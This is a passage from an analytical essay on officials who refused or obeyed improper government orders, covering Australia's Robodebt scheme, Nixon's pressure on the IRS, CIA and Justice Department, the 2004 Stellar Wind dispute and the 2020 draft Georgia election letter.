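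DSS sent its objections to DHS on 20 January. Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then produced a draft briefing for the minister, Scott Morrison, that no longer mentioned averaging or a change in the law. After further exchanges between the departments, the version Morrison signed on 20 February said that the law would have to change. Changing it would have been awkward because the government needed the votes of minor parties and independents in the Senate. Greggery (2023), who was senior counsel assisting the Commission, points out in *Justice for Robodebt* that many bills from the previous budget were still waiting there. Within a week of Morrison's signature, a new DHS draft stated that no legislation was needed. On 25 March, a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that promised "no change to how income is assessed".

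The Commission found that Withnell had deliberately misled Cabinet, and that Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (most senior official) of DHS, had known the paper was misleading and stayed silent. It found that Morrison had failed to ask why the legal position had reversed, and had thereby allowed Cabinet to be misled. Campbell called her failure an oversight. Morrison said he had been told that averaging was an established practice, which the Commission rejected as untrue. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later considered the narrower question of whether each person's conduct was corrupt. It concluded that Withnell had corruptly misled DSS officers in 2015, and that neither Campbell nor Morrison had acted corruptly.

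### What became of the objections

The officials who questioned the scheme after it began in July 2015 included junior staff, a department's acting head and a manager at another agency. Most of these cases come from the Commission's findings or from a list of warnings in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

| When | Objection or query | What followed |
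|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, told her supervisor and a help desk that staff were ignoring evidence that no debt existed | The scheme expanded |
| January 2017 | Taylor wrote to Campbell that the department was misdescribing the scheme | Campbell did not engage with her concerns |
| January 2017 | The acting DHS secretary asked for legal advice on averaging | Campbell returned from leave and had staff stop work on the request |
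| July 2017 | A tax office director asked DHS to stop using its data until it gave an assurance about how it used them | Averaging continued |
| 2017–18 | Kristin Lumley, a DSS assistant director, sought approval to get outside legal advice | Her department declined, then commissioned advice in July 2018, received a draft in August, and the scheme ran for 15 more months |

Taylor came closest to calling the order criminal, writing that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act". The Canberra Times reported that she retired in mid-2017 after her warnings went unheeded. Her messages, like nearly all the others, were objections, and DHS could ignore them because the letters still went out.

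The tax office had more leverage. It was outside DHS's chain of command, and without its data DHS would have had nothing to average. A firm refusal to supply the data might have worked, as Vichy's refusal to supply police did in 1943, because DHS had no obvious replacement. Instead, the tax office asked for reassurance, and the Commission found that DHS's lack of openness had frustrated the tax office's efforts to learn how DHS was using the data.

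Outside checks failed partly because officials controlled what the checkers saw. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry. Pulford then wrote a second legal opinion, which accepted averaging as a last resort. The Commission found that this opinion was wrong in law and that a more senior colleague had put pressure on her. DSS sent it to the Ombudsman and left out the one from 2014. After seeing Morrison's briefing, the Ombudsman asked again, and DSS supplied both opinions with the false explanation that DHS had since adjusted the scheme. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law. Both commissions found that Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and the anti-corruption body classed this as corrupt.

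In March 2017, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions ruled averaging unlawful in one person's case. DHS did not appeal, and continued to average other people's incomes.

### What ended Robodebt

In early 2019 a university student, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. DHS recalculated the debt and reduced it to zero, then disputed whether the court still needed to rule on the scheme. A second applicant, Deanna Amato, brought a case that the department could not dispose of in this way. The department asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion, and he confirmed in September 2019 that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November and conceded Amato's case shortly before the hearing.

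An official's legal opinion therefore helped to stop the scheme, but only when a judge was about to decide the same question. Pulford had given much the same advice in 2014, but senior officials had worked around it. By November 2019 Robodebt had run for more than four years. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Some people had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and by July 2017 the responsible minister knew that two families blamed the scheme.

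### Why so few refusals, and so little effect

Both policies reached the staff as routine work. The Slovenian circular was about tidying a register, and the Australian proposal included an assurance that nothing would change. It seems that orders can look as ordinary to officials in a democracy as they did to the German officials Hilberg studied.

The work was also divided so that few people saw both the harm and the legal problem. In Slovenia the ministry interpreted the law, local clerks deleted names, and other offices later turned people away for not being on the register. In Australia, Taylor could see false debts but had not received the 2014 advice, while the lawyers who wrote it did not raise debts. Wilson had read DSS's objections, but the Royal Commission accepted that she did not know in 2015 that DHS would go ahead with averaging. It added that she had avoided enquiring too closely.

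Control of legal advice probably mattered most. Most of Milgram's participants had stopped when given conflicting orders, but Slovenian clerks heard only the ministry's interpretation. In Australia the lawyers did disagree, but senior officials kept this from most staff, Cabinet and, for a time, the Ombudsman. Greggery also describes a practice of leaving unwelcome legal advice in draft. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments finalise such drafts within three months or record why not, and that legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal.

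Pulford's change of mind is also a reason for caution about the Danish survey, in which lawyers were the least willing to help with an illegal rule change. Her legal training helped her see the problem in 2014 but did not protect her from pressure in 2017.

### Evidence that memoirs lack

People who write memoirs about unlawful orders tend to have resisted them, but an inquiry can also question those who complied and compare their recollections with what they wrote at the time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It could reject a senior lawyer's claim that she had never read an adverse opinion, because emails showed she had asked for and received it. But any notes Campbell made of her first meeting with Morrison about welfare savings no longer existed, and parliamentary privilege prevented the Commission from using officials'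 Senate evidence against them.

The absence of known objections in Slovenia is weak evidence that nobody objected. The Slovenian case came to light mainly through lawsuits about the rights of the Erased, and the judges had little reason to ask what each clerk had said to a supervisor. Without the Royal Commission, the public would also know much less about the Australian objectors.

Neither case can show how often officials comply, because governments hold inquiries when something has gone badly wrong. Australia's inquiry also began only after a change of government. If DHS had accepted Whitecross's advice in January 2015 and dropped the plan, there would have been no false debts and no Royal Commission, and the public would probably not know about his email.

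## Officials who refused and officials who complied under Nixon

Successful refusals usually leave little evidence. Richard Nixon's presidency (1969–1974) is a partial exception, because a secret taping system recorded about 3,700 hours of his conversations between February 1971 and July 1973. On the tapes, Nixon gives orders that were never carried out and complains about the people who blocked them. *Too Many Nice Guys* (Koncewicz, 2014) compares the recordings with memos, memoirs and interviews, and concludes that moderate Republicans Nixon had appointed prevented some of his worst abuses of power. But officials carried out other improper orders in the same years, often in the same agencies.

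### Requests to the tax agency

Nixon wanted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to pursue his enemies and leave his friends alone. A 1952 reform had left the agency with only one political appointee, the commissioner, according to Tax Notes' *Nixon Aide Tried to Weaponize the IRS by Pressuring the Commissioner* (2023). The White House therefore could not easily fill the agency with loyalists and had to ask for what it wanted. The sources for the requests below are Koncewicz and the House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974), a collection of evidence from the Nixon impeachment inquiry.

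| When | What the White House wanted | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1970 | A confidential report on tax investigations of the politician George Wallace and his brother | The IRS supplied it | Carried out |
| March 1970 | Audits of 13 people | Commissioner Randolph Thrower refused, for lack of evidence | Stopped |
| November 1970 | A senior enforcement post for John Caulfield, a White House aide | Thrower threatened to resign | Stopped |
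| Autumn 1971 | Tax information on the preacher Billy Graham, the actor John Wayne and others | An assistant commissioner passed it on | Carried out |
| August 1972 | An interview with Lawrence O'Brien, the Democratic Party's chairman, before the election | Commissioner Johnnie Walters objected, then complied | Carried out |
| September 1972 | Audits of about 575 people linked to Nixon's election opponent | Walters refused | Stopped |

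Requests for information may have succeeded more often because they needed only one helpful person. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, told Nixon that he used to have a man who could get IRS material outside official channels. According to Tax Notes, the man had since been promoted out of that position. An audit is harder to arrange quietly, since it normally involves an agent, a case file and a supervisor.

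Thrower's record is mixed. He let a White House aide read the tax records of nine people. After details about Wallace's brother appeared in a newspaper column, he went to the White House and warned Nixon's two closest aides, H.R. Haldeman and John Ehrlichman, that unauthorised disclosure was a crime. In January 1971 he asked to see Nixon to warn him about political influence on the IRS. Nixon's appointments secretary told him that a meeting was unnecessary, and Thrower resigned. Government Executive describes this as a dismissal, quoting a note of 21 January in which Nixon wanted him "removed at the earliest feasible opportunity". Both accounts can be true, since Nixon wanted him out and Thrower had had enough. His refusals stopped two requests and led to the loss of his job.

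Thrower had also overseen the largest political programme at the IRS. In the summer of 1969, under pressure from Congress and the White House, the agency set up a secret unit, later called the Special Services Staff, to examine activist organisations. Within about a year it had information on 1,025 organisations and 4,300 people and had recommended action against 26 groups and 43 individuals, according to Time's *More Evidence*. Eight organisations lost their tax exemptions. In 1975 the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, heard that the unit's list had grown to some 8,000 people and 3,000 organisations. The list included the American Library Association and the civil rights group NAACP, according to AARC's *Internal Revenue Service*.

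Some of the unit's investigations were legitimate, and it had not singled out most of the people on its list for action. But the FBI supplied 43% of its data, and many of the reports the unit received were more about a group's politics than its finances. The unit operated for four years, until a new commissioner, Donald Alexander, closed it in 1973. Nixon threatened to dismiss him but never did.

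### O'Brien and the enemies list

Walters became IRS commissioner in August 1971, after Nixon had asked for someone ruthless who would "do what he's told". While examining the billionaire Howard Hughes's taxes, the IRS learned that Hughes had paid O'Brien a large sum. Walters wanted to leave the matter until after the November 1972 election. Ehrlichman wanted it settled sooner and pressed Walters's superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz. Ehrlichman later told Senate investigators that he had hoped to send O'Brien "to jail before the election", Time reported.

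Shultz passed on the demands and Walters gave way. IRS agents interviewed O'Brien on 17 August and found that he had reported the income. On 29 August Ehrlichman accused Walters by telephone of stalling, and Walters then told Shultz he was willing to resign at any time. Walters later conceded that the IRS "did fold to the pressure" by bringing the interview forward, though he thought it might have moved even faster against an ordinary taxpayer. The plan to jail O'Brien failed because he had reported the income. If he had not, Walters's compliance might have given Ehrlichman the scandal he wanted.

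Less than two weeks later, on 11 September, Dean handed Walters a list of people who worked for or contributed to the campaign of George McGovern, the Democratic presidential candidate, and asked for investigations that would "not cause ripples". Walters warned him that acting on the list would be disastrous, and two days later took it to Shultz, who looked at it briefly and told him to do nothing. Walters sealed the list in an envelope and locked it in his safe. When Dean raised the matter again later that month, Walters told him that he and Shultz had agreed not to act.

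Walters clearly refused the order, and his refusal stopped the audits. The Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation's *Investigation into certain charges of use of Internal Revenue Service* (1973) found no evidence of harassing audits against the people listed. In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee approved an article of impeachment that accused Nixon of trying to obtain discriminatory audits, so Walters's opinion is not the only basis for calling the order unlawful.

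Walters's refusal might not have held for long. On 15 September Nixon said Walters was "finished" after the election, and that Shultz would have to go too if he would not clear out the IRS. Nixon's first choice to replace Walters was George Webster, a lawyer who had lent $5,000 for a secret White House operation. Webster's candidacy failed because Shultz opposed it and Webster had tax problems. By the time Alexander took over, Watergate had weakened Nixon too much for him to try again.

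Walters did not report the White House's pressure to the Justice Department, according to Feinsilber's *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure*, and he gave the list to Congress only in July 1973, after Dean had testified about it. The people on the list were safe, but voters in November 1972 did not know that the White House had tried to have those people audited.

### Research money and a count of Jewish staff

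Nixon also wanted to punish universities for protests against the Vietnam War, above all the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which received more than $100 million a year in federal money. In spring 1972 Ehrlichman pressed Shultz, then head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to cut off the money, but Shultz did not. That May Nixon turned to Shultz's successor, Caspar Weinberger, and approved a plan to let MIT's contracts lapse quietly so that nobody could call it retribution.

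Weinberger complied in part. In August he sent Nixon a progress report, but Koncewicz points out that he took credit for MIT's separation from a weapons laboratory, which was already under way. He also focused on education and health grants, which were worth far less than the defence contracts Nixon cared about. In January 1973 Nixon called this a "dishonest answer" to his request.

Around the same time, three assistant directors at the OMB, Kenneth Dam, William Morrill and Paul O'Neill, went to Shultz at the Treasury and said they would resign before they cut the funds. O'Neill's legal objection was that Congress had decided who was eligible for grants and had given the departments the power to award them, so the president's staff had no authority to overrule either. Shultz told them to leave it with him, and by O'Neill's account they heard the next day that they did not have to carry out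 the order.

This story rests mainly on a 2007 interview with O'Neill and Morrill's written account from 2013, which differ slightly. O'Neill remembered receiving an order, while Morrill wrote that he planned to resign if a call came. If Morrill is right, the three may have stopped the order before it reached all of them. But the tapes support the main point. In January 1973 Nixon complained that Shultz had "torpedoed" the plan, and in March he was still asking for another chance to cut MIT's defence grants. Koncewicz found no sign that anyone worked on it after February. The outcome was close to "stopped", though Weinberger's half-hearted compliance probably helped as much as the threat to resign. No court ruled on the order, so the case belongs in the middle grade.

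In July 1971 Nixon was angry that Harold Goldstein, a career official at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, had played down a fall in unemployment. Nixon suspected a Jewish conspiracy and demanded to know how many of the bureau's senior staff were Jewish. Fred Malek, the White House personnel chief, complied and reported that 13 of 35 were. Within a few months, Goldstein had lost much of his responsibility. When the story became public in 1988, Malek said that he had resisted the request at first and had played no part in Goldstein's reassignment.

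No court examined the count, but an executive order that Nixon had signed in 1969 prohibited religious discrimination in federal employment. The bureau's own staff were in the best position to object, but they probably did not know about the count, since Malek needed little more than a list of names to carry it out.

### The CIA and the Watergate investigation

On 17 June 1972 police arrested five men who had broken into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building in Washington. The FBI soon began to trace their money through a bank in Mexico back to Nixon's campaign. On 23 June Haldeman suggested having the CIA ask the FBI to stay out of it, and Nixon agreed.

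The CIA's leaders complied at first. That afternoon its deputy director, Vernon Walters (no relation to the tax commissioner), told the acting head of the FBI, Patrick Gray, that inquiries in Mexico might expose secret CIA operations. Gray postponed important interviews. Walters then checked and found no operations at risk. When Dean asked over the next few days whether the CIA could pay the burglars' bail and salaries, Walters refused. In early July Gray demanded a written statement that the investigation threatened the CIA's work. Walters refused, and on 6 July he confirmed in writing that the CIA had no reason to object. The FBI then went ahead.

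The order therefore delayed part of the investigation by about two weeks. The refusal worked because the White House had no substitute for the CIA. Only the CIA could credibly claim that its own secrets were in danger, much as only the French police could supply enough men for the roundups of 1942. Gray's demand for something in writing also mattered, because it forced Walters to either lie in writing or refuse openly.

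Even so, the cover-up survived for months. Vernon Walters recorded Dean's requests in memos but did not take the memos to the prosecutors, and Congress first saw them in May 1973. Gray, who had insisted on a written statement from the CIA, later burned documents that Dean had given him in Ehrlichman's presence. The documents came from the safe of one of the burglary's organisers. The conversation of 23 June did the most damage to Nixon in August 1974, when he had to release the recording. He resigned four days later.

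### The Saturday Night Massacre

In May 1973 the new attorney general, Elliot Richardson, appointed his former law professor Archibald Cox as special prosecutor for Watergate. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would dismiss the prosecutor only for "extraordinary improprieties". Cox asked for tapes of nine conversations, and two courts ruled in his favour. In October Cox rejected a compromise from Nixon under which Senator John Stennis alone would listen to the tapes and check written summaries, and Cox would seek no more presidential records.

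On the evening of Friday 19 October, Nixon ordered Richardson in writing to tell Cox to stop using the courts to obtain tapes. Richardson read the letter to Cox but made clear that he was not passing on the instruction. After Cox defended his position on television the next day, Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, told Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson refused, went to the White House and resigned. Haig then gave the order to Richardson's deputy, William Ruckelshaus, arguing that a crisis in the Middle East made obedience essential. Ruckelshaus asked why, in that case, the dismissal could not wait a week. He also refused and lost his post.

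Robert Bork, the solicitor general, was third in line and signed the letter that evening. Bork thought that the president had the right to dismiss Cox, and he had made no promise to the Senate. Richardson and Ruckelshaus, who had refused to dismiss Cox themselves, urged Bork to comply because they feared that Nixon would otherwise install someone from the White House and set off a larger wave of resignations. Bork planned to carry out the order and then resign, but Richardson persuaded him to stay.

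The immediate outcome is plainly "done by someone else", after a delay of a few hours. In November a federal judge, Gerhard Gesell, held that the dismissal was illegal because the department's own regulation allowed it only for extraordinary improprieties. An appeals court later vacated his ruling as moot, so the ruling supports the top grade less firmly than a final judgement would.

The dismissal still failed to achieve its purpose. On the Saturday night, the White House announced that it was abolishing Cox's office and returning the case to the Justice Department. Three days later Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes, and on 1 November Bork appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. Jaworski kept most of Cox's staff and had stronger protection than Cox, because Nixon promised not to remove him without the agreement of leading members of Congress.

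The public and Congress deserve most of the credit for this reversal. More than 300,000 telegrams reached Congress and the White House, most of them calling for impeachment. In an NBC poll, 75% opposed the dismissal, and Nixon's approval rating in Gallup's polls had fallen to 27%, from 38% in August. Members of Congress introduced bills to have judges appoint a prosecutor whom Nixon could not dismiss. The House Judiciary Committee's chairman began assembling a staff for an impeachment inquiry in November, and in February the House authorised the inquiry by 410 votes to 4. Nothing suggests that Nixon would have accepted a new prosecutor without this pressure.

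The refusals made the dismissal look far worse, because two senior law officers had given up their posts over it, and one of them was a Republican whom Nixon had chosen for his credibility. But people were also reacting to Cox's press conference and to pictures of FBI agents sealing his office, and the courts had already ordered Nixon to produce the tapes. No one can know how the public would have responded if Richardson had dismissed Cox himself. The resignations probably mattered a good deal, but only because newspapers, Congress and the courts were free to act on them.

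### Did Nixon's own appointees restrain him?

Koncewicz argues that the officials who refused shared a belief in non-partisan public service, which clashed with Nixon's demand for loyalty. He is right that Nixon's appointees blocked several serious abuses, and the fate of the enemies list is hard to explain without Walters and Shultz. His further claim that such people kept the agencies from becoming political weapons is harder to establish. He studied Republicans who refused, so his cases cannot show how often Republicans in similar posts complied.

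Several of the people who refused had also complied. Shultz protected the people on Dean's list but had helped speed up the investigation of O'Brien. Thrower refused audits while the Special Services Staff grew under him. Weinberger and Malek were also Nixon appointees. Koncewicz acknowledges most of this and suggests that moderates tended to refuse while conservatives tended to comply, but Shultz, a free-market economist from the University of Chicago, does not fit this division neatly.

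Support from others may explain these officials' refusals as much as personal belief does. Walters complied over O'Brien when Shultz was passing on the White House's demands, but refused to act on the list when Shultz backed him. The three budget officials acted together and went to a former superior they trusted. Ruckelshaus refused after Richardson had. These cases fit the laboratory results on rebellious peers and conflicting orders.

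Nixon's dislike of confrontation also helped the officials who refused. He raged about Shultz to his aides but never mentioned the enemies list to Shultz himself. "He never brought it up, so I didn't bring it up," Shultz recalled. Haldeman and Ehrlichman also sometimes failed to follow through on orders, partly because they feared a scandal. Appointees would have found it harder to refuse a president who gave the same orders in person and immediately fired people for ignoring them.

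The White House sometimes used its own people when agencies seemed too slow or unwilling. Nixon's aides decided that the FBI was not pursuing Daniel Ellsberg hard enough for leaking a secret history of the Vietnam War, and in September 1971 a White House team burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Webster's $5,000 helped to pay for the burglary. Two of its organisers, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, went on to plan the Watergate burglary. Reluctance inside the agencies may therefore have harmed Nixon more than any single refusal, because it led the White House to rely on men who were later caught.

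## The resignation threats at the US Justice Department in 2004 and 2021

In March 2004 and again in January 2021, senior Justice Department officials warned the president that they would resign together. Both presidents gave way, and the officials who had made the threats stayed in their posts. In 1973, by contrast, Richardson and Ruckelshaus left office one after the other, and Nixon got the letter firing the Watergate special prosecutor from Robert Bork, who was third in line.

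### A programme that the department had approved

Three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some communications without court orders. The programme, called Stellar Wind, covered the content of certain phone calls and emails. It also collected telephone and internet *metadata* in bulk, including who had called or written to whom and when. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required the government to get an order from a special court for such surveillance inside the United States. The administration's lawyers argued that Congress could not limit the president's power as commander-in-chief to watch an enemy in wartime.

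Bush renewed the programme about every 30 to 45 days, and each time Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the renewal "as to form and legality". No law required him to, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009), the fullest account of these events. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, said the certification reassured the NSA and would be politically useful if Congress ever reviewed the programme.

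Ashcroft had certified the NSA's surveillance programme about 20 times by the end of 2003. He relied on one lawyer, John Yoo, whose opinions no colleague checked. The White House had allowed only five Justice Department officials to know about the programme, and it kept Yoo's opinions from the NSA's own lawyers. After Yoo left in May 2003, his successors, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found that he had misdescribed what the NSA was collecting and had not addressed FISA's section on wartime surveillance. The 2004 refusal followed more than two years of compliance and might not have happened without a change of staff in one small office.

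Philbin and Goldsmith objected to only some of the surveillance without a court order. Because the programme was already running, they asked whether reasonable legal arguments could support it, an easier test than whether it fitted the best reading of the law. Most of the programme passed. One part, the bulk collection of internet metadata, set off the confrontation, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet ‘metadata’ logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft* reported from a leaked document.

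### From the hospital to the Oval Office

On 4 March 2004 the deputy attorney general, James Comey, explained the problem to Ashcroft, who told him to get it fixed. Three hours later Ashcroft fell ill with severe pancreatitis, and Comey took over his powers. The current authorisation was to expire on 11 March. At a White House meeting on 9 March, Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives, but Comey refused to certify the renewal.

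The next evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, Bush's chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had hurried there ahead of them. Ashcroft, who had had surgery the day before, raised his head from the pillow and explained his objections. He said it didn't matter what he thought, because Comey was the attorney general now. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes. Gonzales later testified that they had wanted Ashcroft to know that congressional leaders supported the programme, and that they would not have sought his approval if he was unfit to give it. Three of those leaders disputed his account of their views.

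Bush renewed the programme on 11 March, and Gonzales certified it in the attorney general's place. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, agreed to carry on, and the surveillance continued without delay despite Comey's refusal. Hayden cited the support of the congressional leaders, the department's earlier approvals, and his own lawyers' advice that the programme was legal.

Comey then drafted a resignation letter. He later named eight other people who he believed were ready to resign, including Goldsmith, Philbin and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI. One of the eight, James Baker, told the inspector general's investigators that he had considered resigning but decided to stay. Another, Daniel Levin, gave Comey a signed resignation letter to use as he saw fit, in case it helped persuade the White House. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, Mueller wrote that he would have to resign if Bush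 ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general.

The officials refused to endorse the programme and threatened to resign over it, but they did not tell their staff to stop working on it. On 12 March Comey decided that the department and the FBI should keep cooperating with the NSA, and Goldsmith wrote a memo explaining that the president's interpretation of the law bound the whole executive branch.

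That morning Comey told Bush in private that Mueller was about to resign. Bush complained that he was hearing of the legal problem at the last minute, though Goldsmith had begun raising it with Gonzales in December. Bush then told Mueller to work out a solution with Comey. On 16 March Gonzales sent Comey a letter saying that the president had already settled the legal question. But the same day Gonzales asked Mueller whether he would resign if Bush went ahead anyway, and Mueller said he would have to consider it seriously. By the next day Bush had decided to change the programme.

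Gonzales later said the prospect of resignations was not the reason for Bush's decision, but he cited executive privilege and gave no other reason. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that the prospect of resignations appeared to have been a significant factor. The timing supports this conclusion, since the White House had heard the legal objections for months and gave way within a week of the threats.

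Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the surveillance court's presiding judge, was also putting pressure on the White House. On 14 March she learned that the renewal lacked the department's certificate. She intended to exclude anything derived from Stellar Wind, even indirectly, from applications to her court. According to a department memo, this would have "virtually crippled" applications in terrorism cases. The government could not easily do without Comey's signature, even though it had no legal force.

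### What stopped and what came back

emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013), a post on a national security blog, quotes the NSA inspector general's account of what followed. On 19 March Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk and gave the NSA a week to stop and to block access to what it already held. The NSA did so on 26 March. The two agencies immediately began looking for a way to start again.

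| Part of the programme | After 26 March 2004 | When the surveillance court took over |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk internet metadata | Stopped | July 2004 |
| Bulk telephone metadata | Continued on the president's authority | May 2006 |
| Content of calls and emails | Continued on the president's authority, within narrower limits | January 2007 |

The bulk collection of internet metadata resumed after 110 days. On 14 July Kollar-Kotelly granted the department's application in all key respects, relying on a part of FISA meant for devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. The court found that the need to detect terrorists outweighed a limited intrusion on privacy. Its order let a small group of analysts search the data, starting only from addresses they had reason to link to terrorism. They could not base that suspicion solely on activities protected by the First Amendment, such as political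 speech. The NSA had to log every search and destroy the data after four and a half years.

The NSA soon broke the order by collecting data outside its limits. The court found that this resulted from "deliberate actions by NSA personnel", not a technical failure. On 9 August Bush also authorised the NSA to search some of the old metadata again for a limited purpose. The government told the court about this but did not ask its permission.

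The outcome for internet metadata is therefore "changed", after collection stopped for three and a half months. The order belongs in the middle grade because Goldsmith and Comey judged that the original collection had no legal support, but no court ruled on it at the time.

Without the threats, the NSA would very probably have carried on past 26 March, as it had already done for two weeks without the department's approval, though it is less clear for how long. Bush told Comey and Mueller that he would shut the programme down on 6 May if Congress had not fixed the legal problem by then. If he would have kept his word, the threats brought the stop forward by about six weeks. Goldsmith distrusted such assurances, and a list of grievances he wrote at the time included "lies" about shutting down.

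The other two parts of the programme suggest what might have happened to the internet metadata without the threats. No one threatened to resign over the telephone metadata, and the department took that to the court only in 2006, after *The New York Times* revealed that the government was wiretapping without court orders. David Addington, Cheney's counsel, was openly hostile to the court. Baker recalled him saying, "We are one bomb away from getting rid of this obnoxious Court." The comparison is rough because the legal problems differed, but it suggests that the threats brought the internet metadata before a judge perhaps two years earlier than would otherwise have happened.

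### A letter to Georgia

By late December 2020 President Donald Trump had lost the election to Joe Biden, and his attorney general, William Barr, had resigned, leaving Jeffrey Rosen as acting attorney general. Jeffrey Clark ran the department's environmental division and was acting head of its Civil Division. Clark (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that he had about 1,400 lawyers under him when he left the administration.

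On 28 December Clark sent Rosen and Rosen's deputy, Richard Donoghue, a draft letter asking Georgia's governor and legislature to convene a special session on the election, according to Talking Points Memo's *Jeff Clark Urged DOJ Officials To Block Biden Georgia Win*. The draft said the department had identified significant concerns that might have affected the result. The department had found none, and Barr had said publicly that Biden won fairly. The Week's *New records show how fiercely Trump DOJ loyalists fought to help* reports that Donoghue replied within hours, "There is no chance that I would sign this letter". Rosen also refused in writing.

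Clark told Rosen on 2 January that Trump was thinking of making a change, and the next afternoon he said Trump had offered him Rosen's job. Rosen asked for a meeting that evening. *In Their Own Words* (2021), the Republican account by the Senate Judiciary Committee's minority staff, lists the others who joined Trump, Rosen and Clark in the Oval Office: Donoghue; Steven Engel, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel; and the White House lawyers Pat Cipollone, Eric Herschmann and Patrick Philbin. Philbin had helped to write the legal analysis behind the threats of 2004.

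The meeting lasted two and a half to three hours. According to Rosen's testimony, which Common Dreams (2021) quotes from *The Washington Post*, Trump began by saying that Rosen wasn't going to do anything to overturn the election. Donoghue and Engel then said they would resign if Clark took over, and Cipollone threatened to leave too. According to the ABA Journal's *Justice Department lawyers threatened mass resignations if Trump appointed loyalist to pursue*, Trump also heard that every assistant attorney general would resign and that US attorneys, the department's chief prosecutors around the country, could follow. Donoghue asked what it would say about Trump's leadership if hundreds of people resigned within 48 hours. Engel said Clark would be leading a "graveyard", according to E&E News' *Report details Jeffrey Clark’s last-ditch plea to Trump*.

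Trump decided to keep Rosen and not to send the letter. Donoghue remembered him saying, "We're not going to have mass resignations." Clark tried to change Trump's mind, but Trump said no again.

### Two accounts of why Trump gave way

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Democratic majority concluded that the country had been half a step from a constitutional crisis. The Republican minority concluded from the same testimony that Trump had taken advice. On their account, the letter was Clark's own idea, and Trump listened to everyone and twice rejected both the letter and Rosen's removal. They also point out that on 30 December Trump accepted, without arguing, Rosen's reasons for not suing six states in the Supreme Court.

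That episode is fair evidence that Trump sometimes gave way to advice alone. But on the letter, Rosen and Donoghue had already been refusing for six days, and Trump had responded by considering a new attorney general. The minority's own report includes Donoghue's view that Trump did not grasp how serious his advisers were until the meeting, where he learned that they would resign. Together with Trump's remark about mass resignations, this makes it likely that he backed down because of the threat.

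Clark argues that a lawyer does nothing wrong by proposing a draft that nobody sends. He described the episode as a "factual and policy dispute" among the department's most senior lawyers, according to the D.C. Board on Professional Responsibility's *Report and Recommendation of Hearing Committee Number Twelve* (2024). The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that supports him, stresses that he sincerely believed there had been fraud. In July 2025 a majority of the board recommended that he lose his licence for attempting "flagrant dishonesty", according to Bloomberg Government's *Jeffrey Clark Faces Disbarment Over 2020 Election* (2025). The recommendation does not bind the city's Court of Appeals, which makes the final decision.

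In May 2026 the Justice Department (2026), again under Trump, sued to stop the disciplinary proceedings against Clark. It argued that the local authorities were punishing him for internal deliberations. Twenty state attorneys general objected that the suit would exempt federal lawyers from local discipline, according to Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*. Clark has invoked executive privilege and says he has no authority to waive it, so the public record of the meeting comes mostly from people who opposed him.

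It is uncertain whether the letter was lawful. Donoghue testified that he did not think Trump's instructions involved anything illegal, and Rosen said Trump's decisions were within his authority. But Rosen's chief of staff drafted a resignation letter, in case Trump removed Rosen, that accused Trump of giving direct instructions to use the department "for improper ends", according to ABC 17 News' *Justice official accused Trump of using DOJ to push election fraud claims*. On this evidence, the plan falls in the bottom grade as an untested order, and Trump never formally gave that order.

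### Would the letter have changed the election?

Clark would almost certainly have sent the letter if Trump had appointed him, because he wanted to and would have had the authority. The threats therefore stopped the letter, but it is much more doubtful that they also saved the election result.

Congress was to count the electoral votes on 6 January, three days after the meeting. The states had certified their results, and courts had rejected dozens of challenges, according to WHYY's *Report details Trump’s all-out bid to overturn election results*. Georgia's legislature was not in session, and Governor Brian Kemp had already refused to call it back. The state's election officials were also resisting pressure from Trump.

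The electoral vote count also made Clark's plan unlikely to succeed. Biden had 306 electoral votes and needed 270. Losing Georgia's 16 would have left him with 290, and losing the two largest disputed states, which had 36 votes between them, would have left him with exactly 270. At least three states would therefore have had to replace their electors in three days. Even then, Congress could have thrown out the certified votes only if both houses agreed, and Democrats controlled the House of Representatives.

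The letter could still have done damage, because it would have given state legislators and members of Congress an official reason to call for delay. Nobody can say how the crowd that attacked the Capitol on 6 January would have reacted to it. But Trump kept trying to overturn the result after the meeting, so the officials had stopped only one of his attempts.

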